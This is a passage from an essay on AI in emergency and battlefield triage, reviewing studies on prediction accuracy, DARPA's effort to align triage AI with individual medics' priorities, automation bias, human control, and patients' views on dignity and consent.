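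More surprisingly, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Whatever the nurses noticed was either already in the record or too little help to raise the score. A specialist with time to examine Anna and Ben might still add something, since triage nurses see each patient briefly and admission is a cruder question than survival. But anyone who makes the common argument that people should stay involved because they notice things the record leaves out should now have to show that this extra knowledge exists.

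AI has also beaten doctors at diagnosis. Researchers gave o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 76 cases from a Boston emergency room, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. At initial triage, epocrates reports, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for the attending physicians. The researchers called for controlled trials, partly because the model worked only from text. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the gap has probably widened. Better diagnosis should improve survival forecasts, but it does not determine how patients should be ranked for treatment.

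Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, divided 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital among three triage systems and found much lower odds of death with the AI-supported one than with the Manchester Triage System, a conventional method. This is not reliable evidence that AI triage saves lives. The study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, who matter most in a crisis, and Boğa warns that staff enthusiasm for a new system may explain some of the difference. The ethics committee's approval is also dated seven months after the last patient visit.

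Mass-casualty triage, where helpers may not reach everyone in time, is harder to test on real patients. DARPA runs a competition in which robots assess actors and mannequins on simulated battlefields. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that looked for signs such as heavy bleeding and laboured breathing in 20 casualties. At first, it got only 14 per cent of the possible findings right, largely because its sensors kept failing. The figure rose to 53 per cent after the team added rules from emergency experts about which signs tend to occur together, so that the robot could infer what it had not seen. It still missed or got wrong nearly half the findings, which would be unacceptable in a medic, but it may be useful where no medic can go.

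AI now seems to predict as well as triage nurses in several ordinary tasks, and sometimes better. None of these studies tested an AI that allocated scarce beds on its own, and none shows how often doctors or AI would pick the patient with the better chance from a pair like Anna and Ben. How well clinicians do with the AI's advice is a separate question.

### When no answer is correct

Better forecasts cannot settle who should get the bed if people disagree about the aim of triage. As Robbins argues, no later event can show that choosing Anna or Ben was a mistake, so testing for accuracy cannot determine whether the hospital should count lives or years of life.

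Some researchers hope to fill this gap by having AI learn from people's moral choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined whether simple models could capture how people make such choices by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee and compared three pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, number of dependants and criminal record. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose proposal to train AI on moral surveys DeVita criticises, co-wrote the study, so the doubts it raises come partly from a supporter of the idea.

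Models of moral choice often assign each feature a fixed weight and add up the results, for example by giving a patient one point for every year on the waiting list. Several participants reasoned differently. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and some decided that waiting time mattered only once it reached that range. In a model with fixed weights, the step from one year to two would count as much as the step from four to five. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, and others gave priority only to those with young children. Many ignored small differences.

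People can also give weight to the same fact for different reasons. One participant might hold a patient's drinking against him because it could damage the new kidney, and another because he brought the illness on himself. A model trained only on their choices could not distinguish their reasons until they considered a patient who had given up drinking, when they might choose differently.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. A model fitted to their first answers would have preserved views some of them later abandoned. Keswani and colleagues think a good model should reflect this kind of deliberation but ignore noise. That is a reasonable aim, but someone has to decide which changes of mind were deliberation and which were noise.

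Answers from 20 people to hypothetical questions can't show what AI is unable to learn. A more flexible model could learn thresholds, and a language model could use people's reasons as well as their choices. The bigger obstacle is that the participants disagreed, splitting 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 in the two comparisons that everyone saw. A model that predicted all 20 people perfectly would reproduce those splits, and the hospital would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, hold a lottery or do something else.

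### Copying a trusted medic

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes the In the Moment programme as concerned with decisions on which trusted people disagree and no correct answer exists. The programme avoids this disagreement by having the AI copy one person at a time. It began with battlefield triage, and its manager expected it to support both fully automated decisions and systems that people could override. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities.

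To test this, the researchers first have to measure a medic's priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use medics' choices in triage dilemmas to measure four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
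- *Personal safety* is the priority that the medic gives to staying out of danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

A medic's results on these attributes become the target that the AI tries to match. Kitware built software to do this, and *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. For each option, a language model writes brief reasoning and then gives a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute. Researchers give the model five worked examples first, and they can average its scores over several runs. A formula, rather than the language model, then selects the option whose scores are closest to the target, measured by Euclidean distance.

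Suppose a drunk soldier has crashed into a civilian's car, and both are equally badly hurt. Carla and Dev are two invented medics from the soldier's unit. Carla's targets are 0.7 for merit focus and 0.4 for affiliation focus, while Dev's are 0.3 and 0.8.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Carla | Distance from Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
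| Treat the civilian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The AI treats the civilian first when it copies Carla and the soldier first when it copies Dev. An advantage of this method is that anyone can inspect the scores and the target to see why the answer changed. But the formula weights every attribute equally unless a designer changes the weights, and equal weighting is itself a value choice. The formula also uses only the attributes in the target. If the soldier were bleeding to death and the civilian had a broken wrist, Carla's AI would still treat the civilian first, unless the designers had added medical urgency to the target or it had affected the language model's scores.

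Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, and it matched targets better than rival methods did. McVay and colleagues then tested aligned AI with 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from an AI that matched their priorities, a baseline AI with no target, and an AI that matched them badly. Participants rated how much they trusted each AI and chose which they would rather delegate to.

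Participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 per cent of the forced choices. Yet the correlation between alignment and trust was only 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Squaring either correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that alignment accounted for, about 5 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Someone who trusts one system slightly more than another will choose it every time if she has to pick one, so repeated choices can make a weak preference look strong. The medics also could not choose a human colleague or keep the decision themselves. Their choices show which machine they preferred, but a medic who prefers the aligned machine may still not want any machine to decide.

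Kitware's descriptions of the programme are inconsistent on this point. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a target of raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 per cent. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the same figures as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far more dramatic change. The difference matters because the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity, is meant to enable delegation with no human supervising.

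McVay and colleagues report that the attributes predicted whom participants treated and evacuated first in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move around and act freely. This makes the measurements more credible, but it does not show whether the participants' priorities were good.

### The British trial

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with DARPA's methods at two military sites in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that participants worked through dilemmas at a desk and then in virtual reality. The factors studied included whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or a victim first, whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable, and how much they valued quality and length of life. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic"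 whose priorities matched or clashed with theirs, and said whether they would delegate to that medic before learning that it was an AI.

Hiding the AI was a sensible way to stop people's feelings about machines from affecting their answers, but it meant that participants never knowingly agreed to delegate to a machine, which is what the programme wants to understand. If Susienka is right that a person has to bear the weight of such a decision, participants might have judged the same choices differently had they known that no person was bearing it. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives neither results nor the number of participants, so the trial does not yet add to the American evidence.

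Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating decisions to AI could save lives, because medics could triage larger groups faster. That would be true if the AI made good decisions and speed were the main problem, but greater confidence in a bad system would lead to more deaths.

### Shared priorities can be wrong

People's willingness to delegate to a system that shares their priorities is poor evidence that they should. A medic who favours his own unit will probably trust an AI that also favours it more than one that treats everybody alike, but a casualty from another unit has no reason to share that trust.

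Two of the four American attributes are especially awkward because the law of war already settles how much they should count. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic may not make an injured attacker wait because he is to blame, or treat a comrade sooner out of loyalty. So some of the decisions that the programme treats as having no right answer do have one, at least in law. An AI that faithfully copied Dev would break the rule whenever his preference for his own unit outweighed medical need.

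DARPA's researchers can measure a preference without endorsing it. They could use their tests to show medics biases they did not know they had, and could stop the AI from copying those biases. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds a steerable model, which users can adjust to different values, must decide which attributes users may adjust. The researchers could fix affiliation focus at zero for everyone. But the AI would then match medics like Dev less closely, and if the programme's hypothesis is right, they would trust it less. The designers would then have to choose between keeping the medics' trust and making the system more trustworthy.

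The other two attributes suit the method better. Reasonable medics can disagree about how much danger to accept, or when to leave one casualty to look for others, and no rule of medical urgency fully answers either question. But if every medic's AI had its own target, copied from an individual, a casualty's chances would depend on whose settings the machine used. Automated triage was supposed to remove that kind of luck. Commanders could avoid this by choosing one target for everyone and publishing it, but they would then be setting a common rule, and would need a better reason for it than one trusted medic's opinion.

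## Whether a person advised by AI still decides

Suppose a fault in the data leads the hospital's AI system to recommend Ben, and the specialist on duty gives him the bed. If she weighed the recommendation and found it convincing, she made a decision, though a bad one. If she would have approved whichever name appeared, the software in effect made the decision and she only signed it. Doctors can also sign a correct recommendation without deciding anything, and nobody is likely to notice.

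### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A doctor who accepts all advice or rejects all of it doesn't show this ability.

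Researchers can measure reliance by recording a person's answer, showing them the AI's advice, and seeing whether they change the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this reveals nothing when the person and the AI agreed from the start. A hospital therefore learns very little about reliance from a high approval rate. If the specialist and the system independently favour the same patient in 95 cases out of 100, only the other five can show whether she would overrule it, and the hospital can identify those five only if it knows what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

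The bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a working system would, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians thought it came from a machine or a human expert, so the Israeli rule that one specialist must consult another carries some of the same risk.

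### Trials with wrong advice

Training doctors to be critical of AI does not seem to fully protect them from its errors. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the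 course may still have helped.

Hiding the AI's mistakes helps only partly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time on their own and 50 per cent after seeing its predictions. Another group saw, in place of those predictions, a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy partly recovered, but these clinicians left more patients without treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction might mean the patient had the condition, yet some may have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is a problem for any plan in which software handles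 the clear cases and passes the difficult ones to a person, because the way it hands over a case can influence the person's decision.

The format of the advice matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while a diagnosis alone or a list of five possibilities brought no clear improvement. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent among those who saw the reasoning. Giving doctors several options therefore doesn't guarantee that they will choose independently. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so better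 advice may explain part of the gain.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning system on 72 physicians, with planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light whose color was based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The gain is useful, but a physician who rejects advice because the light is red may just be deferring to the three rating models instead of ChatGPT.

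These trials deliberately include errors far more often than good software would make them, so they cannot show that advice does more harm than good. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The results are less encouraging for open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. In a later trial on choosing treatments, AI improved physicians' decisions, but *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that the physicians still did no better than the AI alone.

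Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and it bears on triage because the specialist cannot confirm Anna's 60 per cent by looking at her.

### The Copenhagen alerts and what followed

An accurate adviser can also fail because people ignore it. In 2018 and 2019, Copenhagen's emergency services ran software that analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared 318 real arrests in which dispatchers saw the alert with 336 in which the system hid it. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference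 that chance could explain. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0 per cent of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5 per cent.

The trial analysed only real arrests, so every alert in the comparison was correct, and dispatchers still missed 22 of the 318. But on an ordinary shift they could not know which alerts were correct. More than four in five were false alarms, and the software gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. People who hear that many false alarms can reasonably start to discount the alerts. Dispatchers without alerts also caught nine in ten of the arrests in the trial, which left little room for improvement.

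Following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests, but it would have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people whose hearts had not stopped, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught. Whether this is worth it depends partly on who else is waiting for an ambulance, which was not part of the software's calculation.

The main trial since then addressed that question. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when several lower-priority patients were waiting for the next ambulance. A program marked the patient it rated most at risk, and the dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing. The ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3 per cent of cases with the program's advice and 62.5 per cent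 without it. The result is fragile, since Spangler and colleagues say that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only these two randomised trials of AI in dispatch and judged the Swedish one to be at high risk of bias.

The Swedish dispatchers chose the program's top patient 80.9 per cent of the time when they could see its ranking and 54.0 per cent when they couldn't. They also chose faster with the ranking, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the right patient would have got the ambulance in 72.2 per cent of cases if the dispatchers had always followed the program. The actual rate was lower because dispatchers overruled the program in a fifth of cases, where following it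 would have raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Overruling the program therefore did more harm than good, at least as measured by vital signs.

Dispatchers also made little use of the program's colour coding, which showed its recommendation in red when it was confident and in orange when it was not. Red recommendations were for the right patient 78.5 per cent of the time and orange ones 67.4 per cent, but dispatchers followed both about equally often.

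### Measuring control in a simulated pandemic

None of these trials measured whether people felt in control or acted on their own values. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They used the same kind of simulation as the earlier Dutch study of seven health professionals, but with 21 participants from outside medicine. In each round, a participant played a doctor who had to assign 16 patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or home care, which was unlimited. Patients kept arriving and could die while they waited.

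Participants first worked alone. They then tried the earlier study's three designs in random order: advice, divided patients, and autonomous triage on their prior instructions. The researchers measured three kinds of control:

- *Subjective control* is whether people feel in control. Participants rated this themselves and said how content they were with four of the decisions.
- *Normative control* is whether decisions follow official guidelines. The researchers counted how many decisions a medical expert considered compliant.
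- *Moral control* is whether decisions reflect the person's own values. Participants had said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, and the researchers checked each decision against their answers.

The abstract suggests that participants had more control when the AI advised them or divided the patients with them, but neither their own ratings of control nor their contentment differed significantly between the designs. Compliance with the guidelines differed most clearly. It was highest when participants and the AI divided the patients, next highest when the AI advised, and no better when the AI had full autonomy than when participants worked alone. Overall, only 54 per cent of decisions complied, partly because there were too few beds to give everyone the recommended care.

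The measure of moral control failed. Scores were close to zero in every round, including the one in which the AI applied the participant's stated values by formula. A working measure should have found some agreement in that round. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that asking people about their values did not make them reflect deeply enough.

Participants reported a lower moral load when the AI decided alone than in any other round. Danaher would count this as relief from a tragic choice, and Susienka as a sign that nobody felt the burden of the choice. The finding may mean less than either reading suggests, because one of the rated statements was "I had to make choices that I would have been reluctant to make", and someone who made no choices would naturally agree with that less. Still, several participants said they felt less involved, and Van den Bosch and colleagues recall that medical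 experts in the earlier study distanced themselves from the AI's decisions despite instructions to stay critical.

In the simulation, more patients survived with advice or divided cases than under autonomy. This is weak evidence against autonomous triage in general, because the simulation's health model was not claimed to be medically accurate and the AI was a simple formula from 2021 that couldn't plan ahead. Some participants seemed to save an intensive-care bed for a sicker patient who might arrive later. The compliance measure could penalise this, since the expert judged each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. The sample was small, and trained doctors might have controlled the AI better.

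### Moral advice and the sense of responsibility

AI advice can change people's moral judgements as well as their factual beliefs. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Before answering, participants read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

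A person can be influenced and still make her own decision. A specialist who changes her mind because a colleague or a machine pointed out something she overlooked is exercising moral agency well. But most participants in this experiment did not notice the influence, which is worrying because a doctor who thinks a view was hers all along has no reason to re-examine it. If a hospital's software always recommended the patient with more years to live, its specialists might gradually come to share that priority and believe they had chosen it. This lends some support to Robbins's fear that machines will change our values, although we cannot infer lasting change from a single answer about an imaginary dilemma.

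Advice may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when bystanders might be hurt. An aggressive AI and a cautious one each shifted the cadets' choices. With either AI, the cadets reported feeling less responsible, even though they still made every decision themselves. A doctor who felt less responsible could still choose carefully, but she might also be less inclined to look for the AI's mistakes.

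### Moral crumple zones

People who feel less responsible may still get all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Susienka borrows from Yeung, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but this person protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators got much of the blame. They had not realised that a valve was stuck open, because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

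A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone, because an institution that can't explain a death may find it convenient to blame whoever approved the decision. Even if the hospital gives its specialist only thirty seconds per patient, it can still tell Ben's family that a doctor reviewed his case. But a doctor who approves a bad recommendation despite having ten minutes, the full record and a good reason to doubt it deserves some of the blame.

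Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding information after rejecting a correct one. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 nurses in Shanghai and found them unsure which work was theirs and which was the AI's. One wanted to trust the AI but said that "we do not know what its judgment logic is".

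### Losing skill

A doctor can correct an AI's mistakes only if she keeps the skill to recognise them. The best direct evidence that she may lose it comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

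The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop. Nobody knows whether it would last. Sánchez found no other study that measured such a loss directly. Patients may do better overall if AI is nearly always available, since a separate trial found that it raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The loss matters most when the software fails or is used on a kind of case it handles badly, and hospitals keep a doctor in charge for those occasions. Power engineers worry similarly about operators who seldom run the grid by hand.

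In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the concern to moral skill. In her view, people learn to judge well much as they learn a craft, through repeated practice in noticing what matters and responding to it. Technology that takes away this practice could leave people with good intentions but less skill in acting on them. She also thinks technology could improve moral skill if people designed and used it for that purpose.

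Moral deskilling is a plausible but untested hypothesis, and the colonoscopy study does little to support it. Spotting a growth is a perceptual skill whose results researchers can count, but they cannot count correct moral judgements in the same way. They could test some components of moral judgement, such as whether doctors who have used a triage system for a year still notice that a patient has refused intensive care.

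### A decision or a signature

Van den Bosch and colleagues collect several requirements for human control from earlier work, including enough information to check what a system does and proper training. Together with the evidence on pressure and blame, these suggest five marks that separate a real decision from a signature:

- *Time.* The specialist needs long enough to form a view of her own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, time limits made people rely more on AI.
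- *Information.* She needs to know about the patients, what the system is aiming for and what it leaves out. An operator who sees only that Eastfield ranks first cannot know that the ranking ignores oxygen machines.
- *Competence.* She must be able to judge whether the advice is good. Seniority helps but is no guarantee, since *Stuck on Suggestions* found that experienced people relied less on AI and warns that they may therefore neglect accurate advice.
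- *Authority to refuse.* If she chooses the other patient, the staff must act on her choice. Participants in the Dutch simulation had no such authority once the AI was triaging on their instructions.
- *No penalty for refusing.* She must not risk her job, or face an investigation that she would have avoided by agreeing, merely because she overruled the system.

The last mark does not exempt her from criticism. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* points out that triage nurses remain accountable whether they rely on an AI's recommendation or override it. That is fair if the hospital judges both choices by the same standard. If it reviews only cases where nurses overrode the software, agreeing with the software becomes the safer choice for them, even when the software is wrong.

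A doctor may still approve a recommendation without thinking, even when all five marks are present. The marks make a real decision possible, but to know whether its doctors are making one, a hospital has to see what they do when the advice is wrong. Securing the marks in a working hospital or control room is a practical problem, and a hard one when every minute counts.

They also don't ensure that the decision is a good one. The Swedish dispatchers had most of them. They consulted the nurses, could send the ambulance to a different patient from the one the program recommended, and did so in about a fifth of cases. They were really deciding, but on the trial's own measure, more of the sickest patients would have got the first ambulance if the dispatchers had always followed the program's recommendation.

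## What patients want and what their autonomy requires

Ben may not care whether the specialist weighed the AI's recommendation or only signed it if he gets the bed, but he may care a great deal if Anna gets it. According to the philosophical argument from dignity, he loses something when a machine chooses, whatever he feels about it. Researchers have asked people how they feel about such decisions.

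### How dignified a decision feels

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked 478 North Americans to imagine being a patient. Each read two or three short stories in which a healthcare professional or an AI app made a decision about them from the same data. Some stories concerned a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the patient needed a donated kidney or one of a hospital's scarce ventilators. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect. These were the average ratings:

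| Decision | Human, good outcome | AI, good outcome | Human, bad outcome | AI, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

When the patient needed a kidney or ventilator, ratings were about half a point higher if the patient received it, whoever decided. Having a human decide raised ratings by only 0.18 to 0.26, which could be due to chance. In diagnosis, having a human decide raised ratings by 0.30 to 0.41, and the outcome made no significant difference. Formosa and colleagues conclude that people care more about who decides when the decision is a diagnosis, and more about the outcome when resources are scarce. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result."

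The contrast is probably less sharp than this suggests. The 0.26 gap between human and AI refusals was nearly as large as the 0.30 gap in diagnosis, which was significant partly because it was based on more responses. The researchers also counted getting a diagnosis as the good outcome, since it explained the patient's symptoms. In some stories, the good outcome was therefore a diagnosis of skin cancer, so outcomes unsurprisingly seemed to matter less there.

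Participants also rated how dehumanised they felt, and the AI did worse throughout. Even an AI that gave them the kidney or ventilator scored 3.31, higher than the 3.01 for a human who refused it. This counts against Huq's suggestion that an impersonal machine may harm people's dignity less, although he has a contemptuous official in mind and the human in these stories was an ordinary professional. But one participant whom a human had turned down also felt "treated as a number in an equation".

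### When people prefer a program

Formosa and colleagues did not tell participants how good the app was. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) provided performance information in their University of Essex study, *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* Participants preferred human staff when the technology performed equally well, although the study's full title describes autonomous technology as "a compelling alternative to humans".

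In one experiment, 153 British residents judged whether staff or a computer program should manage waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. They saw how the program compared with staff at avoiding errors, avoiding bias, and deciding and communicating intelligently, then gave a rating from −3 (staff) to 3 (the program). When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24, a mild preference for staff. It rose to 0.33 when the program was better at avoiding errors and equal otherwise, and to 0.89 when it was much better. An advantage in either of the other two qualities also reversed the preference. But in another experiment, participants still found a program with top marks for compassion and average marks for everything else less acceptable than average staff.

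The researchers also told some of 310 participants that the decision-maker had to follow strict rules, and told the others that it had to invent its own. This did not significantly affect which decision-maker they preferred. Much of the argument about delegation depends on the distinction between applying a preset rule and using one's own judgement. Either the participants do not share the philosophers' concern, or a short description failed to convey it.

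Both studies found that people prefer a human when they have no reason to think the machine is better, so they agree more than they first seem to. They also put people in different positions, since participants in the North American study imagined having just been turned down for a ventilator, while those in the British study chose a system for other people's physiotherapy. Nobody has varied the stakes, the point of view and the quality of the AI in a single experiment, so it is unclear which matters most. Better performance does not always persuade people to choose AI. Rolison and colleagues describe earlier work by Longoni and colleagues in which people preferred a physician's assessment even when a program was more accurate, because they thought the program would not account for what was unique about them.

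### Surveys of patients

Hospital patients support AI in medicine generally much more than in triage. Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 198 patients in Aachen, Germany. About 87 per cent favoured using AI in diagnosis, but only 28 per cent favoured it in triage and 17 per cent for selecting patients. Among those who supported AI in medicine, nearly three-quarters did not want it used for triage.

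These patients ticked the uses they favoured, so those who left a box empty could have been unsure or opposed. They answered in 2022 and 2023, when only a quarter of them had used AI. Those who said they knew more about AI were more willing to have it used in triage, and attitudes may have changed as more people have started using it.

Larger surveys suggest that patients mostly want a doctor in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, who generally viewed AI favourably but wanted physicians to lead decisions. The hospitals recruited whichever patients were convenient, so the result may not hold for whole populations. According to *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society, British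 transplant recipients are wary of unsupervised AI in high-stakes tasks. Their view is especially relevant because donated organs are always scarce.

Fear of mistakes does not fully explain this. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 per cent of respondents wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, but only 29 per cent thought AI would make more errors than doctors. Accuracy still matters to some people. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* found that most patients preferred doctors who use AI, but some would trust AI alone if it diagnosed better.

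None of these studies asked how much chance of survival a patient would give up to have a human decide. Someone who ticks "the doctor should decide" may have a deep conviction, or a mild preference they would drop if an AI improved their chance of survival by half a percentage point.

### Feeling respected and being respected

Suppose the AI gives the bed to Anna, and the hospital sends a kind doctor who tells Ben she chose Anna herself. Ben may feel respected, but the hospital has lied to him. Ben might still feel insulted if a specialist had examined both patients and chosen Anna for good reasons. The ratings Formosa and colleagues collected show the same difference between feeling respected and being respected, since people who got the ventilator rated identical procedures as more respectful.

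Surveys therefore cannot show whether a machine's decision violates anyone's dignity. Susienka could be right or wrong about what doctors owe their patients, whether or not patients prefer the AI.

People's reactions are still some evidence of whether they are being respected, because respect is partly a matter of convention. Refusing to shake someone's hand is an insult only where people take it as one. If nearly everyone in a town would feel degraded by a machine refusing them care, a hospital that knew this and automated triage just to save a little money would be treating them with some contempt. It would have a stronger justification if the machine saved many more lives. Patients who feel like numbers may also stop trusting the hospital.

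Formosa and colleagues recommend putting a "human face" on allocation decisions, whoever makes them. This is good advice as long as the person presenting a decision is honest about who or what made it.

### What a patient can consent to

A patient can feel respected even while doctors ignore her wishes, so autonomy has to be considered separately from feeling respected. She normally exercises autonomy by consenting, which means understanding a proposed treatment and freely agreeing to it. In an emergency this may take a minute, as when a doctor explains what a ventilator does and the patient nods. If she cannot respond and nobody knows whether she has refused treatment, doctors generally treat her on the reasonable assumption that she would want to live, though she has not consented.

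Consent also covers only what happens to the patient herself. Anna can accept or refuse intensive care, but her agreement does not entitle her to the bed. *A philosophical approach to rationing* defends rationing by defining people through their relationships, so that autonomy includes responsibilities to others. It isn't clear that defending rationing requires redefining autonomy, because Anna's authority over her own life never included authority over a bed that Ben also needs. That is true whether a doctor, a committee or a program decides, so automating triage does not take away a choice patients used to have.

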